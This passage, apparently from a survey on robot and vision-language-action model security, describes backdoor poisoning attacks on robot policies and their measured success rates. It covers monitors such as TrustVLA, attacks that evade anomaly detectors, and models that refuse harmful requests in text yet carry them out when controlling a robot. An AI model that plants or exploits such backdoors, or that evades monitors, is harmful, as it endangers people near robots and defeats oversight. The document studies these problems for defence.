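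Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks with a backdoor that makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell the altered model from an unaltered one. The theorem requires a first layer that is a fixed random matrix, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. VLAs usually start with a pretrained image encoder, so they don't meet the first condition. Another group's method applies to language models, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use.

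The black-box result matters more to someone buying a robot. It was proved for classifiers, and a VLA outputs movements, but the signature argument doesn't seem to depend on the output being a class. If the result also holds for VLAs, no feasible set of test runs can show that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. The backdoors researchers have actually put into robots may still be detectable, because they have been measured in experiments but not proved undetectable.

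### What AttackVLA measured

Most studies before *AttackVLA* tested their attacks on only one model, OpenVLA, in simulation. *AttackVLA* compares six adversarial attacks and three backdoors on three models: OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. The simulated trials use four suites of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks. The physical trials use π0-fast on a seven-joint Franka Emika arm. By default, the backdoor attacks poison 4% of the demonstrations.

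The definition of success differs between backdoors, so the rows below are not directly comparable. Ranges give the results for different versions of the trigger.

| Backdoor | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The robot fails its task | 98–100% | 98–99.5% | 99% | Not tested |
| TabVLA | The arm stays still throughout | 94.5–97% | 74–95% | 93–95% | 20% |
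| BackdoorVLA | The robot performs a whole sequence chosen by the attacker | 75% | 52% | 48% | 50% |

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it carry out another task from start to finish. BackdoorVLA, the benchmark's own attack, succeeded in every OpenVLA trial on one suite but in only 19% on LIBERO-10, the most varied suite. Its success rate on π0-fast is 43% in the paper's introduction but 48% in the results section, and the overall average of 58.4% agrees with the 48%.

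The physical results are evidence that such backdoors can work outside a simulator, but they need careful reading. The arm with BackdoorVLA completed 60% of its normal tasks when no trigger was present. An adversarial patch in the same experiments had a 42.5% success rate, counting any task failure as a success. An arm that fails 40% of its tasks without an attack would score 40% on that measure.

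*AttackVLA* also tested several simple defences against BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA. Adding noise to the camera images made no difference. Screening the instructions with a language model lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 55%. Putting a protective sentence before every instruction lowered it to zero, but the robot also failed all its ordinary tasks.

### Looking for the trigger during operation

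TrustVLA is a monitor that checks each image while the robot works. The defender needs a copy of the model with readable internal values, permission to change images before the model acts on them, and a small set of clean runs from the place where the robot will work. The defender does not retrain the model, has no poisoned data or example of the trigger, and does not know where the trigger might appear.

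The method relies on a pattern that Fu and colleagues found in models poisoned by two different attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE. OpenVLA divides each image into a grid of 256 patches. At every layer, the monitor calculates how uncertain the model is about each patch:

EU = V / (S + V)

V is the size of the model's vocabulary, and S is V plus the total evidence that the patch provides for the vocabulary entries. Uncertainty varies from patch to patch in a normal scene, but a trigger makes it almost uniform. The patches around the trigger also gain influence in the later layers.

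The monitor then works in three steps:

- It combines several signs of this pattern into a score, R, and raises an alarm if R exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from the clean runs alone, as a high percentile of their scores plus a safety margin.
- After an alarm, it picks out small regions that gain influence in the later layers, covers each in turn and recalculates R. A region counts as the likely trigger only if covering it brings R back below the threshold. It can take up at most 16 patches, about 6% of the image.
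- It fills in that region to match the surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model. If no region passes the test, the robot should stop.

The covering step is important because a model's attention also concentrates on the objects it is supposed to handle. In a separate comparison, a version using attention alone restored 74% of triggered runs on average, against 88% for the full method.

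In simulation, the monitor flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs with BadVLA and all 2,000 with INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack, which by the rule of three puts the false alarm rate below about 0.15% per run. At that limit, a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day could still raise a false alarm as often as about once a week. The rate also depends on how many clean examples the monitor has for calibration. In a separate check on stored measurements, it wrongly flagged 17% of clean cases with five examples and 2.5% with 40.

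Without a defence, no triggered run succeeded. With TrustVLA, the success rate across the four suites was 84–98% against BadVLA and 87–97% against INFUSE, close to the rates without a trigger. An alternative defence, which resets the weights that differ most from a clean base model, left BadVLA almost fully effective and INFUSE 60% effective. On clean runs, the model took a little over 100 milliseconds per decision, and the monitor added about 6 to 21 milliseconds.

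Results on a physical arm running a model called π0.5 were weaker. The trigger cut success to 1 of 30 attempts on both the strawberry and the block tasks, and TrustVLA raised it to 15 and 24, respectively. With only 30 attempts each, the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 33–67% and 63–90%. Even without a trigger, the poisoned model succeeded on the strawberry task only 17 times, so most of the remaining failures there may be due to the damaged model rather than the monitor.

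Fu and colleagues limit their claim to visual triggers that occupy a small part of the image. They don't promise recovery if the trigger changes the whole image, is part of an object the robot needs, or reaches the model through something other than the camera. The claim also excludes large changes in the surroundings and attackers who design around the monitor, although the monitor flagged all 100 triggered runs in a small test of such attackers. Even within the intended scope, repairing the image in crowded scenes could disturb nearby objects that mattered to the task. An owner whose robot uses a model on someone else's server usually can't read the model's internal values.

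Covering suspicious regions of an image works only against visual triggers, and this limit already matters in practice. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the trigger was in the robot's own state rather than its surroundings, so there was no suspicious region to cover. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across five models and five tasks on a physical arm. The attacks in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) cut one anomaly detector's detection rate from 96–98% to 1–18%, although other behavioural checks still flagged them.

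### Provenance, signatures and retesting

A provenance record lists where a model's demonstrations, base checkpoint and fine-tuning came from. An owner can use it to reject unknown sources and to trace every affected robot when a source turns out to be bad, but it doesn't establish that a known contributor's data are clean. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger check, in which the trainer proves mathematically that the agreed training procedure ran correctly. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since their white-box attack changes only those. Producing it would take the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. The check suits customers who only rent computing power, but most robot owners are also paying for expertise.

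A signed checkpoint has a cryptographic signature that no longer verifies if anyone changes the file after signing. This protects against a swapped download or an altered update, as long as the signing key stays secret and the robot checks the signature. As with authenticated sensor messages, the protection starts only when the sender signs. If the maker unknowingly trained on poisoned demonstrations, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

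Independent retesting can expose a model that performs worse than its maker claims, and a second team may happen to include a trigger that the first team missed. Varying the rooms, objects, instructions and starting positions is far more likely to reveal a trigger than repeating the maker's benchmark. Owners should also retest after any further training, but they can't count on that training to remove a backdoor. One backdoored model completed 488 of 500 tasks without the trigger and none with it, even after another round of fine-tuning on clean data.

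## Telling an attack from a fault in service

Suppose the office robot rolls into a glass partition. Its operator finds a dented bumper, a cracked pane and a collision in the log. LiDAR pulses often pass through clean glass, so an ordinary sensing failure is the most likely explanation. But a forged speed command, a backdoor trigger on the far wall or a worn brake could have caused the same damage.

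Stops and detours are even less useful for telling an attack from a fault, because a robot routinely makes both for good reasons. It may brake for a phantom obstacle, a passing child or dust on a lens. Failures after spoken instructions are also ambiguous. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which harmless rewording, such as "grab the red ball" instead of "pick up the red ball", could change what a robot did. An operator who sees a robot fail after a visitor speaks to it therefore can't conclude that the visitor attempted a jailbreak.

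### Anomaly, diagnosis and attribution

Detecting an anomaly means establishing that something departed from normal. Diagnosis means finding out what caused it, and attribution means finding out who did.

At the partition, the dent settles the first question. An engineer can then diagnose the cause by elimination, provided the robot kept the right records:

- If the wheels did not turn as commanded, the engineer suspects the brakes, the motors or tampering between the controller and the wheels.
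- If the wheels obeyed a command that the robot's own planner never issued, the command came from an intruder or a badly configured program.
- If the planner issued the command because the LiDAR reported open space, the cause may be the glass or a spoofed signal.
- If the LiDAR reported the partition and the robot drove on, the learned model failed, with or without a backdoor.

Each branch ends with at least one innocent and one hostile explanation, so the engineer needs further tests. Sending a second robot along the same route would show whether the glass causes false readings in every LiDAR of that type. Replaying the saved images through a clean copy of the model may expose a backdoor. This kind of investigation depends on the robot's interpretability, which Feng and colleagues propose measuring by how well people can trace its actions back to its inputs.

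Identifying the attacker takes even more evidence. A network address points to a device, which may be borrowed or stolen. Shared credentials make identification harder, since a login with the Go2's factory password shows only that somebody knew a password common to every unit. Police, insurers and courts may need to know who the attacker was, but an engineer can usually block the route they used without knowing.

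### An unnoticed second controller

Some attacks produce few signs that an operator would notice. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory published on 27 July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the mobile app for this rugged four-legged robot.

One flaw let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An operator whose robot makes an emergency stop will normally look for an obstacle or a fault. Another flaw let a person with a modified app join a session the legitimate operator had already opened. The intruder could intercept the video and partly interact with the robot while the operator stayed connected and noticed nothing. The remaining flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator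 and prevent them from regaining control. The lost connection is obvious, but wireless robots also lose their connections for ordinary reasons.

INCIBE traces the shared-session flaw to missing checks on the client and the session. If the robot's records rely on the same session, they may attribute the intruder's commands to the operator. The advisory records no exploitation of any of the three flaws, but operators would struggle to report an intrusion they could not detect.

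The advisory also states that no solution had been reported at that time. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a news article from December, repeats that statement and gives no later update. The manufacturer may have fixed the flaws without announcing it. An earlier advisory on the robot from October 2025, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), lists one critical and two high-severity flaws in another software version.

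### How often a flag means an attack

A monitor could try to sort incidents into faults and attacks automatically. How far an operator can trust it depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that faults cause one incident per robot-month and attacks cause one per 10,000 robot-months. The monitor flags 95% of the attacks and 5% of the faults. A fleet of 1,000 robots would then produce these numbers in ten months:

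| Cause | Incidents | Flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 10,000 | 500 |
| Attacks | 1 | 0.95 |

About 0.19% of flags are correct (0.95 / (500 + 0.95)). Staff would investigate some 500 faults to find one attack, taking about 1,000 hours at two hours each.

In terms of odds, an incident is 1 to 10,000 to be an attack before the flag. The flag is 19 times as likely after an attack as after a fault (95% / 5%), so it raises the odds to 19 to 10,000. This makes the flag useful for deciding which incidents to look at first, but very weak grounds for calling the police. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one fault in 10,500. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a low rate would take more than 30,000 recorded faults without one false flag.

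A second source of evidence helps far more than a modest improvement to the first. Suppose the robot also checks whether every command came from a registered device. It finds an unknown sender in 90% of attacks, and in 0.1% of faults, when a technician has just bought a new laptop. If the two sources err independently, both respond to an average of 0.855 attacks and 0.5 faults in the ten months, so an incident that sets off both has about a 63% chance of being an attack. But if the fleet's staff wait for both, they will miss 14.5% of attacks instead of 5%.

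The quality of the second source matters as well as its independence. A second independent monitor with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as the first would raise the share of correct flags to only 3.5%. If the two monitors shared a camera, a smeared lens could set off both. If the second monitor flagged half of the faults that the first had flagged, only 0.36% of the joint flags would be correct. The device check can also miss laser pulses and backdoors, because these attacks lead the robot's own planner to issue the harmful command. Detecting them requires other evidence, such as a second kind of sensor or a comparison with a clean model.

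The base rate can change quickly. If someone publishes a working attack and incidents rise to one per 100 robot-months, 16% of the original monitor's flags will be correct, even with no change to its software.

### Failure detectors for learned policies

Researchers who build monitors for learned robot policies have mostly worked on the narrower question of whether the robot is failing at its task. Their detectors find anomalies but do not identify the cause.

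*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. Its most consistent version scores how unlikely the current camera images and robot state are compared with those in successful runs. A method called conformal prediction then uses the scores of other successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each moment of the task. If the engineer chooses a 5% false alarm rate, at least 95% of new successful runs should stay below the threshold throughout, as long as they resemble the runs used to set it.

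In service, robots often meet conditions unlike those used to set a detector's thresholds. Xu and colleagues tested a real two-armed robot on a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and on a spill with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, some versions of the detector flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. An operator who moves a robot to a redecorated office could face similarly frequent false alarms.

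The detector in *SAFE* (2025) takes a VLA's internal values as input and learns from both successes and failures. In some models, these values fall in the same region whenever the robot is failing, whatever the task, so one detector can cover tasks it never trained on. But the detector outputs only a single score for the likelihood of failure, which limits diagnosis because a dropped pot and a frozen arm can produce the same score.

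Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, estimate how much of the task remains. During training, they label each moment t of a successful run of length T with the remaining share, 1 − t/T, and fit a linear formula that predicts this share from the VLA's internal values. In operation, the alarm score is

s(t) = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If 20-second deliveries are normal and the probe still predicts 80% remaining after 10 seconds, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The robot is well behind schedule, but the score does not indicate whether it is stuck on a carpet or responding to a trigger.

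*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one part scores the current camera images for signs of failure. Another predicts how the scene will change after the robot's next planned actions and scores the prediction before the robot moves.

These papers use two measures of accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes correctly not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a failed case scores higher than a successful one, and guessing gives 0.5.

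| Detector | Learns from | Accuracy | Average time of first alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | Successes | Balanced accuracy about 76% in simulation, 74% on real robots | Usually before a successful run would have ended |
| *SAFE* | Successes and failures | ROC-AUC on new tasks 0.78 in simulation, at most 0.64 on a real robot | 53% or 75% of the way through, depending on the version, in a later simulated test |
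| Progress probes (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | Successes | ROC-AUC on new tasks 0.90 in simulation, 0.81 on a real robot | 60% of the way through, in simulation |
| ReAP (Liu and colleagues) | Successes and failures | Balanced accuracy 80% in simulation and on a real robot | 40% of the way through, in simulation |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tasks and robots differ and the figures are calculated differently. The 0.81 for progress probes is a ROC-AUC over individual moments, while the other ROC-AUC values are over whole runs. The FAIL-Detect figures average the results of the best-scoring version in each setting, but an operator has to choose a version in advance. ReAP's 40% counts every missed failure as an alarm at the very end, while the corresponding figure for progress probes is defined to exclude missed failures.

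Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran several of the older detectors on the same simulated runs. With false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, their probe caught no failures by a quarter of the way through, 19% by halfway, 54% by three-quarters and 64% by the end. The quicker version of *SAFE* caught 11%, 37%, 59% and 72% at the same points. A warning three-quarters of the way through is useful if the robot is slowly losing its grip on a box, but may come too late if the box has already fallen.

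The results on a real arm are less clear. The paper reports an average ROC-AUC across six tasks of 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's main version, but the per-task results it lists average 0.72 and 0.76, which reverses the order. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 after training on all six tasks and 0.84 when that task was left out of training. With 20 runs per task, such swings are a reason to distrust small differences.

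Methods that warn early can also be poor at telling failed runs from successful ones. In one of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, a method called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm, on average, 16% of the way through failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing.

None of the main experiments in these four papers includes an attack. The closest is in FAIL-Detect, where a person pulls a towel away while the robot is folding it. The robot's cameras would record the same scene whether the person was malicious or clumsy. An attack that makes a robot fumble may well set off these detectors, but they could miss one that makes it carry out the wrong task smoothly, as BackdoorVLA is designed to do. A detector that does well on accidents may also fail against an attacker who studies it, as the attacks by Syeda and Elmahallawy showed with another anomaly detector.

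TrustVLA, by contrast, detects backdoor triggers rather than failures. In simulation it raised no alarms on clean runs, which presumably included some ordinary failures. Running it alongside a failure detector could therefore help distinguish attacks from faults, since alarms from both would point to a backdoor. The combination would need its own tests, because both monitors use the same model's internal values and their errors may not be independent.

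### Records for an investigation

Robot forensics is the collection, preservation and documentation of evidence from robot-related crimes. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (2018) covers working memory on Linux-based robots that run ROS, and works through several cases. Working memory can hold evidence that was never written to disk, such as a running program or an open connection. Its contents are lost when the power goes off, so restarting a misbehaving robot, the usual first response, can destroy the best evidence.

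ROS can also save the messages on chosen topics, with their times, in files called bags. An engineer can replay the minute before the collision and follow the branches of the diagnosis. Storage limits how much a robot can keep, since one uncompressed colour camera at 640 × 480 pixels and 30 images a second produces about 100 GB an hour. A practical design keeps the last few minutes in a loop and makes a permanent copy when an alarm sounds. Engineers then have data for finding the cause even if the alarm cannot identify it. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers examine the period around each alarm to identify the type of failure.

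A bag file shows what a program published, but it proves who sent a message only if the middleware checks identities. An intruder with control of the robot's computer may also edit or delete the file. Tamper-resistant recorders make later changes visible by linking the entries. For entry m_i, the recorder stores

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, m_i)

where H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that is infeasible to imitate with different data. Changing one old entry changes every code after it. An intruder who controls the recorder could recalculate the whole chain, so the recorder should regularly send its latest code to a separate machine. Like a signature, the chain cannot correct data that were already false when they arrived.

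### Whether the cause matters

The robot should first stop safely, before anyone diagnoses the cause. A robot rolling towards a staircase has to stop within a fraction of a second, whether the cause is a worn wheel or an intruder, and an investigation may take days. With a 0.19% chance that a flag indicates an attack, most investigations would also find nothing hostile.

The operator's next step depends on whether the cause was an attack or a fault. A technician who mistakes an attack for a fault may replace a working LiDAR and return the robot to service with the same weakness, while every other robot with that weakness also remains exposed. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a case in which a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher confirmed this on two vacuums he had bought. Stopping or resetting one vacuum would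 have left the certificate's permissions unchanged. Once the manufacturer knew the cause, it fixed the problem in its cloud service, and owners had nothing to install.

Finding the cause of an incident prevents a repeat only if someone then fixes it. The same article reports that 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws in a new public database had confirmed evidence of a fix.

The choice comes down to a comparison of costs. If p is the probability that a flagged incident was an attack, L the loss that a correct diagnosis would prevent and c the cost of investigating, the investigation is worthwhile when

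pL > c

At a probability of 0.19%, an investigation is worthwhile only if L is more than about 530 times c. Suppose another collision would cost 20 times as much as an investigation. The owner of a single robot should then repair it and carry on, but the operator of 1,000 robots with the same flaw could lose up to 20,000 times c and should investigate. With the second source of evidence, the probability is 63% and L has to be only 1.6 times c, so an investigation is worthwhile even for the single robot.

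## What dual use means for a robot

Security researchers call a robot's abilities dual-use when people can use them for harm as well as for useful work. Export lawyers and people who publish research use the term differently, and a robot can be dual-use in one sense but not another.

### Three senses of the term

The legal sense of dual use concerns trade. Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's export-control law, defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including software and technology. According to Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, the definition also covers items that could help make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), include terrorist uses in their definition. BIS's *"Dual use" and other types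 of items subject to the EAR* explains that the rules can also apply to purely civilian goods, so a controlled item is not always dual-use.

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on a detailed list. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines a robot as a programmable, multifunctional mechanism that can position things in three dimensions using at least three servo-devices. A kitchen arm could easily meet that definition, but the robot entries cover only special machines, such as those built for explosives, hardened against high doses of radiation or designed to work above 30,000 metres, and some built for underwater use. A newer list took effect on 20 November 2026, and the summary of changes in *Check your material master* (2026), by the export-control software company AEB, mentions none for robots. The kitchen arm therefore falls outside the robot entries,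 although a different entry might cover one of its parts.

In the functional sense, a capability is dual-use if it serves both the operator and an attacker. The use need not be military, and the attacker may be the owner. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse ranging from a user testing whether the robot will obey a mildly unsafe request to someone planning targeted damage. For most households and offices, the functional sense matters more than the legal one. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy study, similarly finds that the immediate physical risks come from robots already on the market, such as four-legged robots, rather than from fully autonomous military machines.

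The research sense of dual use covers findings, designs and software that help both sides. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, point out that ROS began as civilian software and now supports military robots through a version called ROS-M. They add that military use is not necessarily misuse. The EU's export controls on technology exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, so much of this material falls outside them. Publishing a robot's security flaws is also dual-use in this sense.

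A robot can be dual-use in one sense and not in another. A radiation-hardened arm for a nuclear plant is on the EU list even if a burglar would have no use for it. An ordinary kitchen arm that can pick up a knife is dual-use in the functional sense, but it needs no licence under the robot entries.

### Seven capabilities with two uses

| Capability | Legitimate need | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
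| Cameras and maps | Finding a route and avoiding people | Watching people or learning a building's layout |
| Mobility | Reaching the place where the work is | Following someone, blocking a way out or entering a private room |
| Grip and force | Lifting, opening and carrying | Injuring people, or damaging or taking property |
| Natural-language instruction | Letting people give orders without training | Asking for a harmful action |
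| Remote diagnosis | Finding a fault without a visit | Reading private data or interfering from a distance |
| Updates | Repairing flaws and adding functions | Installing harmful software, possibly on a whole fleet |
| Emergency stop | Preventing an injury | Disabling the robot when someone needs it |

Capabilities are often more dangerous in combination. A fixed camera can watch only one room, but a camera on a wheeled robot can watch any room the robot can enter, and adding an arm lets the robot open closed doors. Righetti and Boulanin consider open-source flight-control software for drones riskier than an open-source surgical robot, partly because mobility allows harm on a larger scale.

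Natural-language instruction makes every other capability easier to use, for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Sinha and colleagues observe that training general-purpose robots to follow free-form instructions and generalise to new tasks also widens the range of possible abuse. A model's training to refuse harmful requests may not carry over to a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models refused 73% of such requests in text, but only 18–25% when the same models controlled a simulated robot.

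Updates are difficult to restrict because the channel that delivers repairs can also deliver attacks if someone compromises it. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) suggest allowing updates only when a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to install malicious software on a moving robot, but it would not protect against an update that someone had tampered with at the manufacturer. Vermeer and colleagues also expect the rule to ensure regular updates, but it would not make the manufacturer write them.

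### The emergency stop

Designers can usually make a capability harder to misuse by restricting who may use it, but restricting an emergency stop can cause an injury. If a robot arm catches a visitor's sleeve, whoever is nearest must be able to stop it at once, without a password. An emergency stop that anyone can use also allows a prankster to stop a hospital robot that is carrying medicine.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robots have two emergencies a year in which a bystander needs the stop button. Suppose also that a login on the button would fail or take too long in one emergency out of five, and that each resulting injury would be as bad as 1,000 lost deliveries. The login would then do as much harm in an average year as losing 2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 400 deliveries. If each malicious stop ruins one delivery, the login is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 400 malicious stops a year.

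One malicious message to a remote stop that halts all 200 of the hospital's robots could ruin 200 deliveries. On the same figures, the benefits of requiring a login would outweigh the drawbacks if it prevented more than two such messages a year. The drawbacks would probably be smaller too, because the staff who use a remote stop are often already logged in. This favours a button on the robot that anyone can press, an authenticated remote stop, and a restart that only authorised staff can perform. The four-legged robot's emergency stop needed no login, like a button, but anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could trigger it without standing next to the robot.

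If a robot stops whenever it loses its wireless connection to its operator, anyone who can interrupt the connection can stop it. But if it carries on, the same interruption can prevent the operator from stopping it. Stopping is also not always safe, since a drone in flight has to come down somewhere. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then move to a safe area and wait for repair.

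They also suggest banning robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, while requiring them to obey keep-away signals from radio emitters around vulnerable sites. A robot can follow both rules only if it can verify the emitters. Because the signals would have to work on every make of robot, many organisations would need credentials, and an outsider could use a single leaked credential to turn robots away from places where they are needed.

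### The argument about command filters

A common protection is to screen instructions before the robot acts on them. *Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (2025), for example, develops a set of seven risk categories for such screening, starting from the public's concerns about drones. A short argument suggests that no filter of this kind can remove misuse completely:

- The task requires the capability.
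- The capability is sufficient for some harm.
- The command alone does not show which use the person intends.
- Therefore a filter that sees only the command must block some legitimate use or allow some harm.

The conclusion follows because such a filter has to treat identical commands identically. Let p be the share of requests with a particular wording that come from someone who intends harm. If the filter blocks that wording, it refuses the legitimate share, 1 − p. If it allows the wording, it serves the harmful share, p. With B as the cost of refusing a legitimate request and H as the cost of serving a harmful one, blocking is the better policy only when

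pH > (1 − p)B

Suppose that one in 100,000 requests for a kitchen knife is malicious, and that fulfilling it is 50,000 times as harmful as refusing an honest cook. Over 100,000 requests, allowing them all does as much harm as refusing 50,000 honest cooks, while blocking them all refuses 99,999. The filter should therefore allow the requests, although some harm will result.

### A knife and a home map

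The premises do not hold equally well in every case. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to hand over a knife. The task clearly requires the robot to grip and carry the knife, but not to move fast. The capability is sufficient for harm because the person who receives the knife could hurt someone. The harm the robot adds depends on who is asking. An adult standing by the knife drawer gains almost nothing from the robot's help, but a small child gains access to something a parent had put out of reach.

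A cook, a child and someone in the middle of a quarrel can all say "hand me the knife," so the words alone don't reveal whether the purpose is harmful. Other commands do reveal a harmful purpose, but the argument requires only that some don't.

Looking at the robot's plan instead of the words does not solve this case. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous instructions, calls an instruction I unsafe if its plan Π(I) contains an action a for which

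harm(a, x) > τ_x

where x is a person, an object or the robot itself, and τ_x is the amount of harm that the designers will tolerate for x. This works for an order to drop a vase, since the damage happens during the plan. When a robot hands over a knife, its plan ends before any stabbing begins, and the plan is identical for the cook and the attacker.

Suppose someone messages a home robot to request its map for a repair. The weakest premise here is that the repair requires sending the map. A technician who wants to know why the robot gets stuck in the hall may need a map of the hall, but probably not of the bedrooms. If the robot can run the test itself, the technician may need only the result. The map is sufficient for harm because it shows a stranger the layout of the home, and an impostor could send the same request as a technician. Checking the sender's identity and requiring the owner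 to open a repair request would expose many impostors. These safeguards would not stop a real technician from keeping a copy of the map, which nobody could take back as they could a knife.

### Information outside the command

The strongest objection is that robots can judge commands by more than their words. Sinha and colleagues give the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. A robot that checks the maintenance schedule can tell whether the request is safe without guessing anyone's intentions. A kitchen robot could likewise accept requests involving knives only from adults with an account, and only in the kitchen.

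*RoboSafe* (2025) offers some evidence that context matters. It introduces a guardrail that takes the robot's situation into account, and reports that GuardAgent, a general-purpose guardrail, averaged a refusal score of only 33% on instructions that were unsafe in context. One example is putting a fork in a microwave and switching it on. This is dangerous whatever the user wants, so a guardrail could succeed on such tasks by recognising the hazard, without recognising the user's intentions.

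Context can help a robot judge intentions, but it is not conclusive. Suppose the robot can hear a quarrel, and quarrels are 100 times as common before malicious knife requests as before ordinary ones. Hearing one raises the chance of malice from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Given the harms assumed above, the robot should now refuse, but about 999 of every 1,000 refusals would still be mistaken. An account check establishes who is asking, but not what they will do. If an authorised cook with bad intentions behaves exactly like an ordinary cook, no filter can tell them apart, just as no detector can find an attack whose signals match normal operation.

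A robot can also respond in ways other than obeying or refusing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests robots that are instructed to abstain, and briefly explain why, when a request is ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), an AI agent that cannot carry out an instruction safely may decline, or it may explain the risk and wait for confirmation. Asking for confirmation helps a user who has overlooked a danger, but someone who intends harm can confirm. The kitchen robot could also put the knife on the counter, which lowers the risk of an accidental cut but not of a deliberate one.

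Most existing tests reveal little about these difficult cases. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that compares models in chat and in robot control, notes that the largest group of earlier benchmarks puts the hazard in the instruction. A filter could do well on those by recognising harmful wording. *SayDo* adds harmless comparison tasks, which are needed to measure how often a cautious robot refuses legitimate work.

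Another objection is that many robots can do far more than their tasks require. Vermeer and colleagues apply the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, under which a robot should have only the hardware and software that its intended use needs, and its makers should have to justify anything extra. Limiting an arm's speed when it hands someone a knife is one way to apply this principle. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the arm has one-sixteenth of the energy at 0.25 m/s that it would have at 1 m/s, and the last half-metre takes two seconds instead of half a second. A sharp blade can still cut at low speed, but the limit prevents a good deal of harm for a small delay and doesn't depend on judging the user. It protects against an intruder only if the intruder cannot raise it through the software they have compromised.

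Least functionality, the principle of giving a system only the abilities it needs, works best for specialised machines. A floor-cleaning robot doesn't need an arm. But buyers of a general-purpose robot are paying for tasks that nobody has specified yet, so it is hard to call any of its abilities unnecessary. The argument about filters rules out a perfect filter on words, but it leaves a lot of room to reduce misuse by other means.

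### Two accounts of capability and risk

Li and colleagues hold that every capability brings its own weaknesses, a view they call the "capability–risk duality" and summarise as "deeper capability entails broader risk". They describe a robot's abilities as nested layers, with perception innermost, and say that a compromise of an inner layer can spread outwards.

RAND's account, by Vermeer and colleagues, describes robotic capabilities as "impact multipliers", which increase both a robot's usefulness and the harm it can do once an attacker gets in. A design change can affect that harm without affecting the ways an attacker can get in, and vice versa. Fitting a stronger motor makes a successful attack worse but creates no new way in. Adding a voice interface to a robot that already has an app creates a new way in but doesn't make the motors any stronger.

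The duality is a sensible way to organise a survey, but "entails" is too strong because some capabilities reduce risk. A camera that recognises fixed marks on a wall can expose false position readings, and a force sensor can stop an arm when it touches someone. Both also give an attacker another component to target, so whether the total risk rises depends on the robot. Li and colleagues do not measure total risk, and the number of studies on each layer does not measure it either.

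Vermeer and colleagues go further beyond their evidence when they warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving hostile users of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The warning assumes that AGI exists, that the robots can run it or connect to it, and that one weakness gives attackers access to many of them at once. The paper gives no probability for any of these. It compares worldwide numbers of robots and AI users with the size of the US federal workforce, but the robot total combines cars, drones and mobile robots, so it doesn't show how many share a flaw. The researchers make a more cautious claim about present-day robots, whose benefits they expect to outweigh the risks in most contexts if operators apply existing security practices properly.

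The case for specialised robots doesn't depend on AGI, because an intruder can do less with a robot vacuum than with a humanoid, whatever software either one runs. But risk also depends on how often intruders succeed, so a humanoid from a careful manufacturer could be a smaller risk than a badly secured vacuum that sells in the millions.

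## Misuse of a robot's movement and force

Unlike a chatbot, a robot may refuse a harmful request in words and still act on it, because many language-driven robots produce a reply for the user and a separate command for the motors. Safety training can therefore prevent a harmful reply without preventing a harmful command.

### Refusing in words, complying in movement

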